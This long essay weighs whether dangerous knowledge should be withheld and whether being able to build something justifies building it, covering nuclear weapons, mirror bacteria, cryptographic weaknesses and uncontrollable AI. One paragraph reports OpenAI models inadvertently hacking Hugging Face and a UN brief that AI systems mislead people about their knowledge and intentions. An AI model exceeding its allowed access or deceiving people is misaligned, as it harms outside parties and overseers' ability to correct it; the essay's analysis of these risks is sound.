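# Knowing how and going ahead: should dangerous technical knowledge be withheld, and does being able to build something justify building it?

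## Finding out, publishing, building and using are different acts

Some technical knowledge could help a person, a company or a state cause a catastrophe. How to build a nuclear weapon is the familiar example. Newer ones concern organisms that no immune system could fight, mathematical flaws in the ciphers that protect the internet, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that nobody could control. Physicists, biologists, security researchers and governments have argued for decades about what to do with such knowledge, often debating at once whether to withhold it and whether to build what it makes possible. These questions need separate answers, because a laboratory can publish everything it knows about a dangerous organism without ever making one, and an army can build thousands of weapons while keeping their design secret.

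Withholding true information is common. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Information Hazards* (2011) that hardly anyone defends ignorance as a general policy, but almost everyone accepts it in some cases. Courts shield jurors from some facts, firms guard trade secrets, and medical researchers don't tell patients which of them received the placebo. Catastrophic cases are harder because the possible harm is so large and most of the people who would suffer it have no part in the decision.

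### From question to use

To say that someone "has" dangerous knowledge leaves open what that person has done and may do next. The phrase can cover at least six acts:

- investigating: asking the question and doing the work that may answer it
- knowing: holding the answer, whether or not anyone else does
- sharing with a few: giving the answer to chosen people, such as those who can repair a fault
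- publishing: giving it to anyone who cares to look
- building: making the organism, the attack program or the AI system
- using: releasing or running what one has built, on purpose or by accident

Permission for one of these acts does not extend to the next. A recent example comes from cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They run such tests partly because early discovery gives defenders time to act. That is a reason to investigate and to tell the people who can make repairs, but not yet a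 reason to tell everyone, since attackers can also read what is published.

Anthropic has not treated all its findings about ciphers this way. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in production. In November the company took a middle course with some results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On 16 November it gave the results to several outside cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It published the results two weeks later, on the same day as CIRG's independent verdict, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

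The lattice attack also shows how far knowing a method can be from being able to use it. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations (a 302-digit number) on a quantum computer, so nobody can carry out the attack, even though the method is public. The group expected improvements soon but left open whether they would ever reduce the computation needed for a real attack. Publishing a method that is harmless now can therefore still help lead to a harmful one.

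Biologists have drawn a line further along, between investigating and building. In an article in Think Global Health, a health policy publication, signatories of an appeal about mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses) oppose creating it unless future research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risk. Their condition makes sense only if some of the research continues. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, also wants international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. The board has also urged governments to treat scientific knowledge as a global public good, according to *Scientific Advisory Board calls for global commitment to open science*, a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The board's two positions are compatible if the guardrails apply to making the organism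 and the openness applies to most of what people learn along the way.

### Information hazards and dual-use knowledge

Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term excludes false information, though that also does plenty of harm. Because a hazard is a risk, it can exist even if no harm ever follows. *What are information hazards?*, a summary of Bostrom's paper by the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of an article about a plausibly dangerous technology that later turns out to be safe. The harm can also be minor, so telling a friend how a film ends creates a very small information hazard.

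Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by what one person conveys to another. In a data hazard, the specific details are dangerous. For example, a burglar needs to know little more than where a family keeps its money and when it will be home.

An idea hazard requires no specifics. Suppose a spectator whispers to a chess player that the position contains a forced win. The spectator has named no move, but the player now knows to look for the win, and the opponent is more likely to lose. Similarly, Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating that an atomic bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one.

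An attention hazard is the risk that drawing attention to information will cause harm, even if anyone could already find the information. Clumsy secrecy can draw that attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

These distinctions matter in practice because a person can withhold the data and still reveal the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and gave no method, but every rival codebreaker could learn from their announcement that there is something to find. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and went a little further, publicly advising people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two long-established families of cipher.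 *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his remark beside the official warnings. Prince was trying to help defenders decide what to replace, but his advice, if it is right, also narrows an attacker's search. Any useful public warning about a fault probably gives attackers some help of this kind.

Calling something an information hazard does not settle what to do about it. Bostrom expressly declines to weigh the harms in his catalogue against the benefits of information. Anyone who argues for restricting information because it is hazardous has to do that weighing and also show that the restriction would work.

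The benefits are often considerable, because much of the knowledge in dispute is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, defenders who want to replace a weak cipher and attackers who want to break it both need to know about its weakness. But the label fits particular pieces of knowledge better than whole fields. Biochemists make mirror-image proteins partly because these seem to last longer in the body, which could make them good drugs. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026), Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on such proteins, says that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. If Oehm is right, the techniques that lead from the molecules to the bacterium are dual-use, but the bacterium itself hardly is.

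### Degrees of withholding

Withholding means any deliberate limit on knowledge, and these limits vary in strictness. The mildest is delay, where the finder publishes everything but does so later, as Anthropic did with its lattice results. A finder can also announce a result without the steps that would let a stranger repeat it.

Sharing a discovery with only a few people is stricter, since most people then learn nothing they could check. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of the withheld discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would tell journalists only that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Security researchers often combine sharing with delay in what they call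 responsible disclosure, telling those who can repair a weakness before they tell the public.

A finder may also tell nobody, as a firm might with a trade secret. The strictest option is not to seek the knowledge at all. In one respect this also sacrifices the most, because people who decline to look deny the answer to defenders as well as attackers and never learn what they gave up.

Restricted access lets vetted people use something without releasing it to everyone. It resembles sharing with a few people, but it can apply to a working system as well as to a finding. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, it planned to limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A tester can use such capabilities without knowing how to build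 a model that has them. Likewise, someone can know how to make a thing without being able to use it.

### Three cases

Mirror bacteria do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set of forms; a mirror bacterium would use the opposite set throughout. Finding out how to make one means learning to make every mirror-image part of a cell and to assemble such parts into something alive, which nobody has managed even with ordinary parts. Scientists might get there in ten to 30 years, according to Glickstein (2026) in *A Policymaker’s Guide to Mirror Life*. Building would mean producing a living cell that divides. Use might consist only of letting it escape by accident. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that immune systems mostly recognise bacteria by the handedness of their molecules, as do the viruses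 and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium could plausibly evade them all and spread through people, animals, plants and soils. They also report that accidents caused most of the roughly 70 known cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human action exposed people to high-risk pathogens. The world can recover from a rare escape of an ordinary germ, but a single escape of a mirror bacterium might be irreversible if it took hold. The harm would fall on people everywhere and on much other life, though some biochemists doubt that the danger is anywhere near so great.

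A weakness in a widely used cipher is a mathematical fact that existed before anyone found it. No repair can remove it, so people can only stop relying on the cipher. Building something from this knowledge means writing a program that turns the weakness into a working attack, and finding the computing power to run it. Using the attack means reading other people's messages or forging their signatures. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in the recent advances, though they still asked industry to upgrade quickly. An attack would harm whoever depends on the cipher. The National Security Agency, in the release that Tsai quotes, says that the most sensitive government networks, critical infrastructure and nearly every other part of modern technology use cryptography. Some messages sent before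 the attack was built would also be exposed, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can.

An AI system beyond human control would be one that people could not reliably correct, limit or shut down. The relevant knowledge includes how to train such a system and the trained model itself, a very large file of numbers that anyone with the right computers could copy and run. Building means training the system, and using means letting it act. The two are hard to separate because developers have to run a system to test it, and it may affect the outside world before anyone has decided to release it. A small early example came in July 2026, when models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.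 A UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on AI deception says there is already evidence that widely used systems mislead people about what they know, intend or can do, which would make a loss of control harder to notice. If a far more capable system did escape correction, it could harm people who had never used it and whose governments had no say in building it.

The remaining questions are whether people may, or sometimes must, withhold dangerous knowledge, and whether being able to build a dangerous thing gives anyone a reason or a right to build it. The answers fall roughly into three views. Some people hold that knowledge should stay open even when it is dangerous, because defenders need it at least as much as attackers do. Others hold that when the possible harm is grave enough, those who have the knowledge should keep some of it from spreading, even if that harms science. Still others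 would let people learn whatever they can but prohibit building the dangerous thing.

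## The case for keeping knowledge open

People who want dangerous knowledge to stay open have several reasons, some of which justify far more openness than others. J. Robert Oppenheimer's speech *Farewell, Los Alamos* (1945) is a striking statement of the case for openness because he had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He gave the speech to its scientists less than three months after two of those bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He told them that nobody can be a scientist without believing that it is good to learn and of the highest value to share what one learns with anyone who is interested. He thought that secrecy undermines the basic purpose of science.

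### Knowledge as a good in itself

Oppenheimer said that knowledge of the world, and the power it gives, is worth having for its own sake. Marie Curie had made a similar appeal in a 1921 lecture, which the philosopher Thomas Douglas quotes in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). She said that nobody knew hospitals would use radium when it was discovered, and that such work must be done for the beauty of science. Her example also suggests a practical argument. If nobody can foresee the benefits of a discovery, anyone who weighs them against the dangers will probably underestimate the benefits.

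Douglas points out that anyone who argues that the intrinsic value of knowledge could outweigh mass death must claim both that knowledge has value in itself and that this value alone settles whether to pursue it. Someone can accept the first claim and still have good reason to reject the second. If the value of knowledge always overrode other values, governments should pay for healthcare, schools and defence only as far as these helped science, which hardly anyone believes.

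The intrinsic value of knowledge is a real reason to investigate and publish, but a serious chance of mass death outweighs it. A defender of openness could reply that a discovery enriches every later generation, while the harm is only a possibility. But a catastrophe could also be permanent, and it would kill people who hold knowledge and would have added to it, so even someone who valued only knowledge would want to prevent it. Withholding a discovery usually causes a much smaller loss, because the discoverers still know what they found, and if they delay publication by a year, everyone else learns it a year later.

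Oppenheimer, too, thought that other things mattered besides knowledge. He ended his speech by reminding his audience that "we are not only scientists; we are men, too", and that the value of science depends on its place in human life. One of his four proposals was that nobody should make any more bombs.

### Liberty and its limits

A person can defend free inquiry without placing special value on knowledge. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. Although publishing affects others, he defended freedom of expression because he thought it almost as important as freedom of thought and based largely on the same reasons.

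Mill did set a limit, which depends on the circumstances in which an opinion is expressed. He thought newspapers should be free to print that corn-dealers (grain merchants) starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who shouts the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house, because there it amounts to urging the crowd to attack.

Mill's example does not fit technical knowledge well. Print is the safer setting for an opinion, presumably because readers have time to think and opponents have time to answer. Opponents cannot rebut a working method for making a pathogen, and printing it puts it within reach of the few people who would use it. But a method contains no call to act, so it is not incitement in Mill's sense. His general point still applies, that expression can lose its protection when it comes close enough to causing harm.

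Mill discusses a closer case, the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he says, the state could rightly ban it. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop those too. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poisons expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose. One of the most famous defenders of liberty thus accepted a mild form of restricted access for dual-use goods.

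A register deters a poisoner who fears prison because it makes misuse easy to detect afterwards. It does little against someone who is willing to die, and detection comes too late for the victims of a pandemic. Knowledge is also harder to track than a bottle, since a buyer can copy it. Mill's own principle therefore seems to permit stricter limits for the gravest hazards than he proposed for poisons. He would probably reply by warning about abuse. He observed that almost any freedom makes some crime easier, so a government that may act before a crime happens can find a pretext for restricting nearly anything. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, but they can sometimes meet it.

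### Correcting mistakes

Mill's best-known argument for free discussion is that people make mistakes. Anyone who silences an opinion because they think it is false assumes that they cannot be wrong. Mill thought we are entitled to rely on a belief only if others have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described the rules by which scientists put this idea into practice. Scientists judge a claim by the same impersonal standards, whoever makes it. They treat findings as common property and owe the discoverer only recognition. Their institutions reward disinterested work, and they examine every belief sceptically. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of common ownership. He thought fraud was rare in science because experts check one another's results, and saw no good evidence that scientists are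 unusually honest people.

This checking can work quickly. On 10 April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen (2024) posted a paper describing a fast quantum algorithm for a mathematical problem whose difficulty underlies much of lattice cryptography. Eight days later Chen added a note, which Schneier (2024) reproduces in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*. Two readers, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick, had independently found a bug that Chen did not know how to fix, and the main claim no longer held. If Chen had shown the paper only to a government, officials might have spent a great deal of money replacing sound ciphers.

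In March 2026, Google announced that a quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources than experts had estimated. It withheld the method but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that they have an answer without revealing it. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that others could then verify the result without receiving "a roadmap for bad actors".

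The proof turned out to be faulty. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm exploited bugs in Google's checking program to forge a proof. The forgery passed every check, though it appeared to show an impossible attack that used none of the resource-intensive operations such an attack requires. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits says it could find the bugs only because Google had published the program with thorough instructions. Outsiders still could not examine the method itself, which Google had not published.

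These cases support openness about claims that may be false. They give less support for openness about a dangerous method that works, and there the argument can favor withholding it, because open criticism would also correct an attacker's mistakes. Google's researchers worried that others would quickly improve their algorithm. Results can also be checked without showing them to everyone, as when a small outside group checked Anthropic's lattice results before publication. A supporter of openness can answer that nobody knows beforehand which reader will spot an error, so a small group may miss one that the wider public would find.

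Mill's point about fallibility also applies to the decision to withhold. Someone who keeps a method secret usually accepts that it works but assumes that publishing it would do more harm than good. That judgement can be wrong, and few people can challenge it if only the holders know the method. The holders can partly meet this objection by publishing their reasons or by letting independent experts examine the method in private.

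### What defenders need to know

Defenders can't repair a weakness they don't know about. Shafi Goldwasser (2026), an MIT professor who won the 2012 Turing Award for helping to lay the mathematical foundations of cryptography, applied this argument to the events of December 2026 in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She argues that people should trust a cipher because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and that the absence of known attacks means little if nobody has tried. She therefore welcomes new attacks, including those that AI finds, because they show which systems to strengthen.

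Goldwasser calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use and people need time to assess and repair them. Her main point, though, is that being careful about disclosing a discovery is different from slowing discovery down. She says that mathematical results won't stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories, and that adversaries may find them even if legitimate researchers stop looking.

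Goldwasser also has a commercial interest, which *Fortune* states above the article. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and which the article mentions by name. The company gains when customers trust cryptography and want more of it, so readers have reason for some caution about her assurance that the foundations of digital security are not crumbling. Her interest matters less for her distinction between discovery and disclosure, which readers can judge for themselves.

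The argument is more seriously limited outside cryptography, because people can replace a weak cipher but not their immune systems. Research on a pathogen may help defenders if it leads to a vaccine or a way of detecting the pathogen early. But some dangerous findings would suggest no defence, so they would help attackers and might give defenders only a warning. Evidence is needed to determine whether attackers or defenders generally benefit more, and the answer probably varies by field.

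Even in computer security, those who favour disclosure often accept a delay. Trail of Bits notes that current best practice is to wait 30 days after releasing a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The firm still wants the details published eventually, because defenders learn from them. Mallory Knodel (2026) puts more weight on patience in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, arguing that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Knodel was writing after about ten days of rumours that had made the state of encryption sound far worse than it was. An advocate of openness might reply that rumours spread most easily when the facts are missing. Both views have merit, since a hasty announcement can mislead people as badly as silence.

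### Secrecy and power

Withholding knowledge also gives power to those who keep it secret. They can use it while others cannot, and they can ask the public to act on claims it cannot test. Manon Bischoff (2026) reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that some experts reacted to Google's proof by asking whether such secrecy would become normal as companies with secrets to keep play a larger part in research. Government secrecy raises the same concern, particularly when an agency such as the NSA both protects its own country's messages and tries to read those of others.

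Merton warned that because most people cannot tell a genuine scientific claim from a false one, others can borrow the authority of science for their own purposes. Open publication limits this abuse by letting independent experts expose false claims. Much of that protection disappears if a company or ministry announces a danger but keeps the evidence secret, even when the announcement is true.

Oppenheimer applied the point to whole countries. He reminded his audience that the United States had 140 million people in a world of two billion. However good its motives, he argued, it should not decide alone how to handle atomic weapons, or even how much to keep secret about them.

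Yet spreading power is not always safer than concentrating it. A government that alone knows how to make a terrible weapon may use it to threaten others, but if the method is public, any group with the money and skill can make one. That could easily be worse, especially when the weapon is cheap and its makers have no territory or population to lose. The worry about concentrated power therefore supports independent oversight of secrets better than it supports publishing all of them. Oppenheimer himself wanted nations to settle the matter together, through a joint commission and a steady exchange of scientists.

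### Leaving the uses to others

All these arguments are meant to show that openness does more good than harm, or that restricting it is wrong. Some scientists have instead said that the uses of their work are not their concern. Years after the war, Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin wrote in 1979 that the use and misuse of knowledge are matters for politicians, engineers and technologists.

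Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism. It holds that people may decide what to investigate or publish without judging how others are likely to use the results. Douglas distinguishes it from the claim that governments should leave scientists alone, which gives scientists a right against interference but not permission to ignore the consequences. A scientist with that right still has to decide what to do, and the right does not help with that decision.

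Douglas begins with the most sweeping version, which he calls Full Isolationism. On this view, nobody, including governments and funding bodies, ever has to consider the likely uses of scientific knowledge. He compares knowledge with other tools that can serve good or bad ends. We expect arms manufacturers to think about what their customers will do, as we do companies that sell weapon parts, or household chemicals that criminals can turn into illegal drugs. These companies may not intend or carry out the misuse, but this at most weakens their duty. Unless knowledge differs in some important way, the people who produce it have a similar duty.

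Research might differ from other risky activities because knowledge has intrinsic value, but that value does not override everything else. It might also differ because researchers often cannot tell what they will discover, let alone who will use it. Douglas accepts this uncertainty but denies that it makes prediction useless. If scientists can see a clear way to turn a result into a weapon, and know that some group wants such a weapon, they have some evidence about the risk. A government deciding whether to sell arms to rebels in a civil war also faces great uncertainty, but few people would let it ignore how the rebels might use them. Assessing every experiment would take too much time, but a specialist agency could do much of the assessment, and simple rules of thumb would identify many of the obvious cases.

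Full Isolationism fails, in Douglas's view, so he turns to a narrower version that frees only individual researchers and research groups from the duty. Its supporters can say that one scientist's restraint makes no difference, because someone else will soon make the same discovery. Douglas has three doubts about this:

- Individuals sometimes do cause a delay. In January 2012 researchers who had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets agreed to pause such work for 60 days. The pause was voluntary and lasted a year, which could be long enough to prepare new rules or defences.
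- Small delays may add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones.
- Even someone whose own contribution makes no difference may have a reason not to join a group that together does wrong, much as a person may have a reason to cut their own carbon emissions.

A better defence of the narrower version appeals to a division of moral labour, in which different people handle different moral tasks. A defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves fair verdicts to the court system. A doctor does the best for each patient, while others decide how to divide a health service's money. Similarly, scientists could pursue the truth while regulators assess the dangers. This would avoid duplicating work and give the job to people with the right expertise. It is the most persuasive case for isolationism, and Douglas takes it seriously.

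But the arrangement works only if regulators do their part, and Douglas found that in 2014 they often did not. Ethics committees mostly examined how researchers treated human subjects, and did not consider how others might misuse the findings. Many funders considered the likely benefits of research but not its potential for harm. There were exceptions, such as a US board that advised on publishing risky microbiology, but large gaps remained. Scientists who have good reason to think that nobody will regulate the use of their work cannot excuse themselves by saying that others will.

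Scientists would keep some responsibility for considering misuse even under better regulation and a well-designed division of labour. Douglas compares a system in which scientists never consider misuse with one in which they make a quick check when the danger is clear and severe. The check takes little effort, because such cases are rare, and it might stop something terrible that the regulators had missed.

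Douglas tentatively concludes only that, in most cases, individual researchers may leave the uses of their work to others, provided that regulators are doing their job. This rule doesn't cover researchers whose work could contribute to a catastrophe, because a clear and severe risk triggers the duty to think about misuse. But that duty is only to assess the risk, and a researcher who does so honestly may still decide to publish, perhaps because defenders need the result or because the danger turns out to be remote.

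Mill had reached a similar position by arguing from liberty. He wrote that society sometimes has good reason not to hold people to account, because they will act better if left to their own judgement or because controlling them would do more harm than good. Scientists often defend their freedom on these grounds. In such cases, Mill concluded, a person's own conscience must act as judge, and must be all the stricter because no one else will judge them.

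## The case for withholding some knowledge

Mill's principle allows limits on acts that harm others, and publishing can be such an act. Suppose someone posts a working method for making a deadly virus and a stranger uses it. The stranger has done the greater wrong, but the people who fall ill are also victims of the decision to publish. Appealing to freedom of inquiry cannot settle whether to publish, because the dispute is about how far that freedom extends.

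### Research that harms other people

In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher imagines research showing that anyone could cause an explosion far larger than Hiroshima's by cooking the right combination of ordinary foods. The result has no good use, and everyone has the ingredients. Kitcher thinks that even the firmest believers in free science may agree that researchers should stop. They would add that the case is extreme, because scientists can hardly ever predict what their work will lead to. That may be true, but people who accept the example accept that the right to inquire has exceptions, even if they think those exceptions are rare.

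Kitcher develops the argument through a different kind of research, on whether some races or one of the sexes are naturally less suited to sought-after positions. For Mill, the most important freedom is to pursue one's own good in one's own way, and free discussion matters because it helps people do that. Kitcher infers that Mill's reasons count against a line of research that would take this freedom away from some people. Suppose that a group already lives worse than others, partly because people used to think it inferior, and that three things are true of research into whether they were right:

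- If people take the evidence to support the old belief, the group's lives will get worse, but if they take it to refute the belief, little will improve.
- The evidence will probably be indecisive, so a careful judge would give the belief a probability of about one half.
- Prejudice will lead most people to treat that evidence as near proof.

The group can then expect to lose from the research and has no real prospect of gaining, so Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do it. Some may claim a right to do it anyway. He replies that respecting rights imposes burdens, which society should share fairly, and that there is no right to free inquiry where it would unfairly burden people who are already disadvantaged.

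Only part of this argument applies to weapons and pathogens. A recipe for a pathogen is dangerous because it works, so the case against publishing it is simpler and does not depend on claims about prejudice or weak evidence. But research on a pathogen may also protect the people it endangers, whereas the research in Kitcher's example offers the group almost nothing. His point about fairness does apply. He argues that researchers have no automatic right to impose a grave risk on people who never agreed to it.

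Kitcher does not want the law to forbid the research he condemns, because a ban would persuade many people that officials were hiding an unpleasant truth and so strengthen the prejudice. *Two Millian Arguments*, a paper on Kitcher's reasoning, suggests that the philosopher Helen Longino's account of free critical dialogue could address his concern without restrictions. Both points are weaker when the danger is technical. Criticism cannot refute a recipe that works, and people who suspect that officials are hiding a recipe still do not have the recipe.

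### An ethics of knowledge

Synthetic biologists design and build organisms or their parts. In *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge* (2010), Douglas and Savulescu imagine that one of them asks an old friend for advice. She has found a cheap way to make medically useful viruses with outdated machines that are common even in poor countries. She hopes to publish the method because it could make many treatments available there. But every major army and terrorist group also has such a machine, and one of them could use her method to make enough vaccine-resistant smallpox to devastate humanity.

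Douglas and Savulescu thought that most bioethicists would have no well-considered answer for her, because their field had mainly asked how scientists carry out research and neglected whether they should produce or spread the results. They called for an "ethics of knowledge" to fill the gap. Governments could leave scientists to handle the risk of misuse themselves, require them to assess it but let them decide what to do, or have an independent body consider some projects before anyone funds, carries out or publishes them.

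Reviewers would also need a test for deciding which work to stop. A precautionary test would stop any work that carried a serious risk of harm, while a harm-benefit test would stop it only if the expected harms exceeded the expected benefits. A "proactionary" test would let it continue unless the risk of misuse was clear and immediate. The friend's discovery might well fail all three, since the machines are already in the wrong hands. The tests would more often disagree about a result that could help a weapon-maker only after years of further work. Douglas and Savulescu do not choose between the tests, but say the choice depends partly on facts, such as whether people tend to exaggerate risks, and partly on how much security matters compared with scientific freedom and economic growth.

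One objection to withholding knowledge is that governments should control its use, not its creation and spread. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist ordered a segment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to his home, which suggests that tighter rules on selling DNA could help. Douglas and Savulescu welcome such measures but doubt that they will always be enough. When physicists were first working on nuclear fission, nobody could see how to prevent its misuse in the politics of the time. Enabling a disaster can also be wrong even if only the misuser is to blame, because whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from whether they acted rightly.

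Pierce (2012), in *Whose ethics of knowledge?*, replied that such a system could be as alarming as what it is meant to prevent, and asked who would decide, in whose interests, and whether the system would work. These concerns are good reasons to limit the power of any reviewing body. They do not help the biologist in the example, who has to decide what to do with her discovery even if no such body exists.

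### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

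Bostrom's main example begins with real events. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

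In this story, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", Szilard has to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Even if he convinces the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the physicists who lose their jobs wonder why, and some of them work it out. One tells a colleague, another publishes in protest, spies take the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves. The government also cannot remove all the glass, metal and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under harsh surveillance.

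Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

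The more damage a weapon does with each use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if such a team could, in the same time, make a germ that killed billions after a single release.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause such destruction would not help much either. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deferred, which in a world of eight billion means over 8,000 people. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one such person or thousands. If the number required could lie anywhere within a range of three to six powers of ten, each equally likely,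 halving the number of such people shifts it by only about 0.3 of a power, or 5 to 10 per cent of the range.

This form of the argument therefore requires a technology that is cheap, usable by many people, and hard to defend against. Nuclear weapons are not cheap, people can replace a broken cipher, and no laboratory can make a mirror bacterium yet. The economist Robin Hanson, in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the common claim that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He has seen no data series that shows this trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. A sudden discovery is still possible without such a trend, but there is less reason to assume that one is near. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

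### What a vulnerable world would justify

Secrecy fails in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, although people often cite the story in favour of secrecy. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover what one person hides. But a stopgap can still be worth having, because even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it matters whether the vaccine or the germ comes first. He therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for easier bombs.

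For the worst cases, Bostrom considers a far more drastic measure: everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they arrived and alert officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments would have to build the system before anyone made the dangerous discovery, because afterwards they might have only hours or days to act. States that refused to join would endanger everyone else, so the scheme might also need a global authority to compel them.

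Many people would think this surveillance worse than the risk it is meant to reduce. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He reaches no overall verdict, and argues only that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Hanson objects that focusing on very unlikely but extreme outcomes when thinking about policy may go badly, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

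Hanson's objection is strong against universal surveillance but much weaker against leaving a method out of a paper. Someone who thinks we are unlikely to invent a technology that destroys civilization by default can reject universal surveillance and still want biologists to withhold a few methods, because that is a much smaller burden. But if others could easily rediscover such a method, withholding it would delay its spread only briefly, and pressure for surveillance would return.

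### Who could use the information

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that biological information can't be sorted neatly into safe and dangerous, because most of it is dual-use and adds only a little to what people already know. How hazardous it is also depends on who might misuse it. A fact that would help a hostile state may be useless to a lone terrorist without the money or skill to apply it. For these reasons, they reject the idea, common in arguments about dangerous knowledge, that openness and secrecy are two ends of one scale.

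Whether researchers should share a discovery can depend on who is likely to misuse it. Lewis and colleagues think that researchers can share something easy to discover if the likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, because those groups probably know it already. But if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery may get them past an obstacle that would have stopped them.

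Statements meant to reduce a danger can also increase it. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and began to develop its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a programme. Secrecy can also increase danger, since well-meaning people may cause an accident if nobody has warned them.

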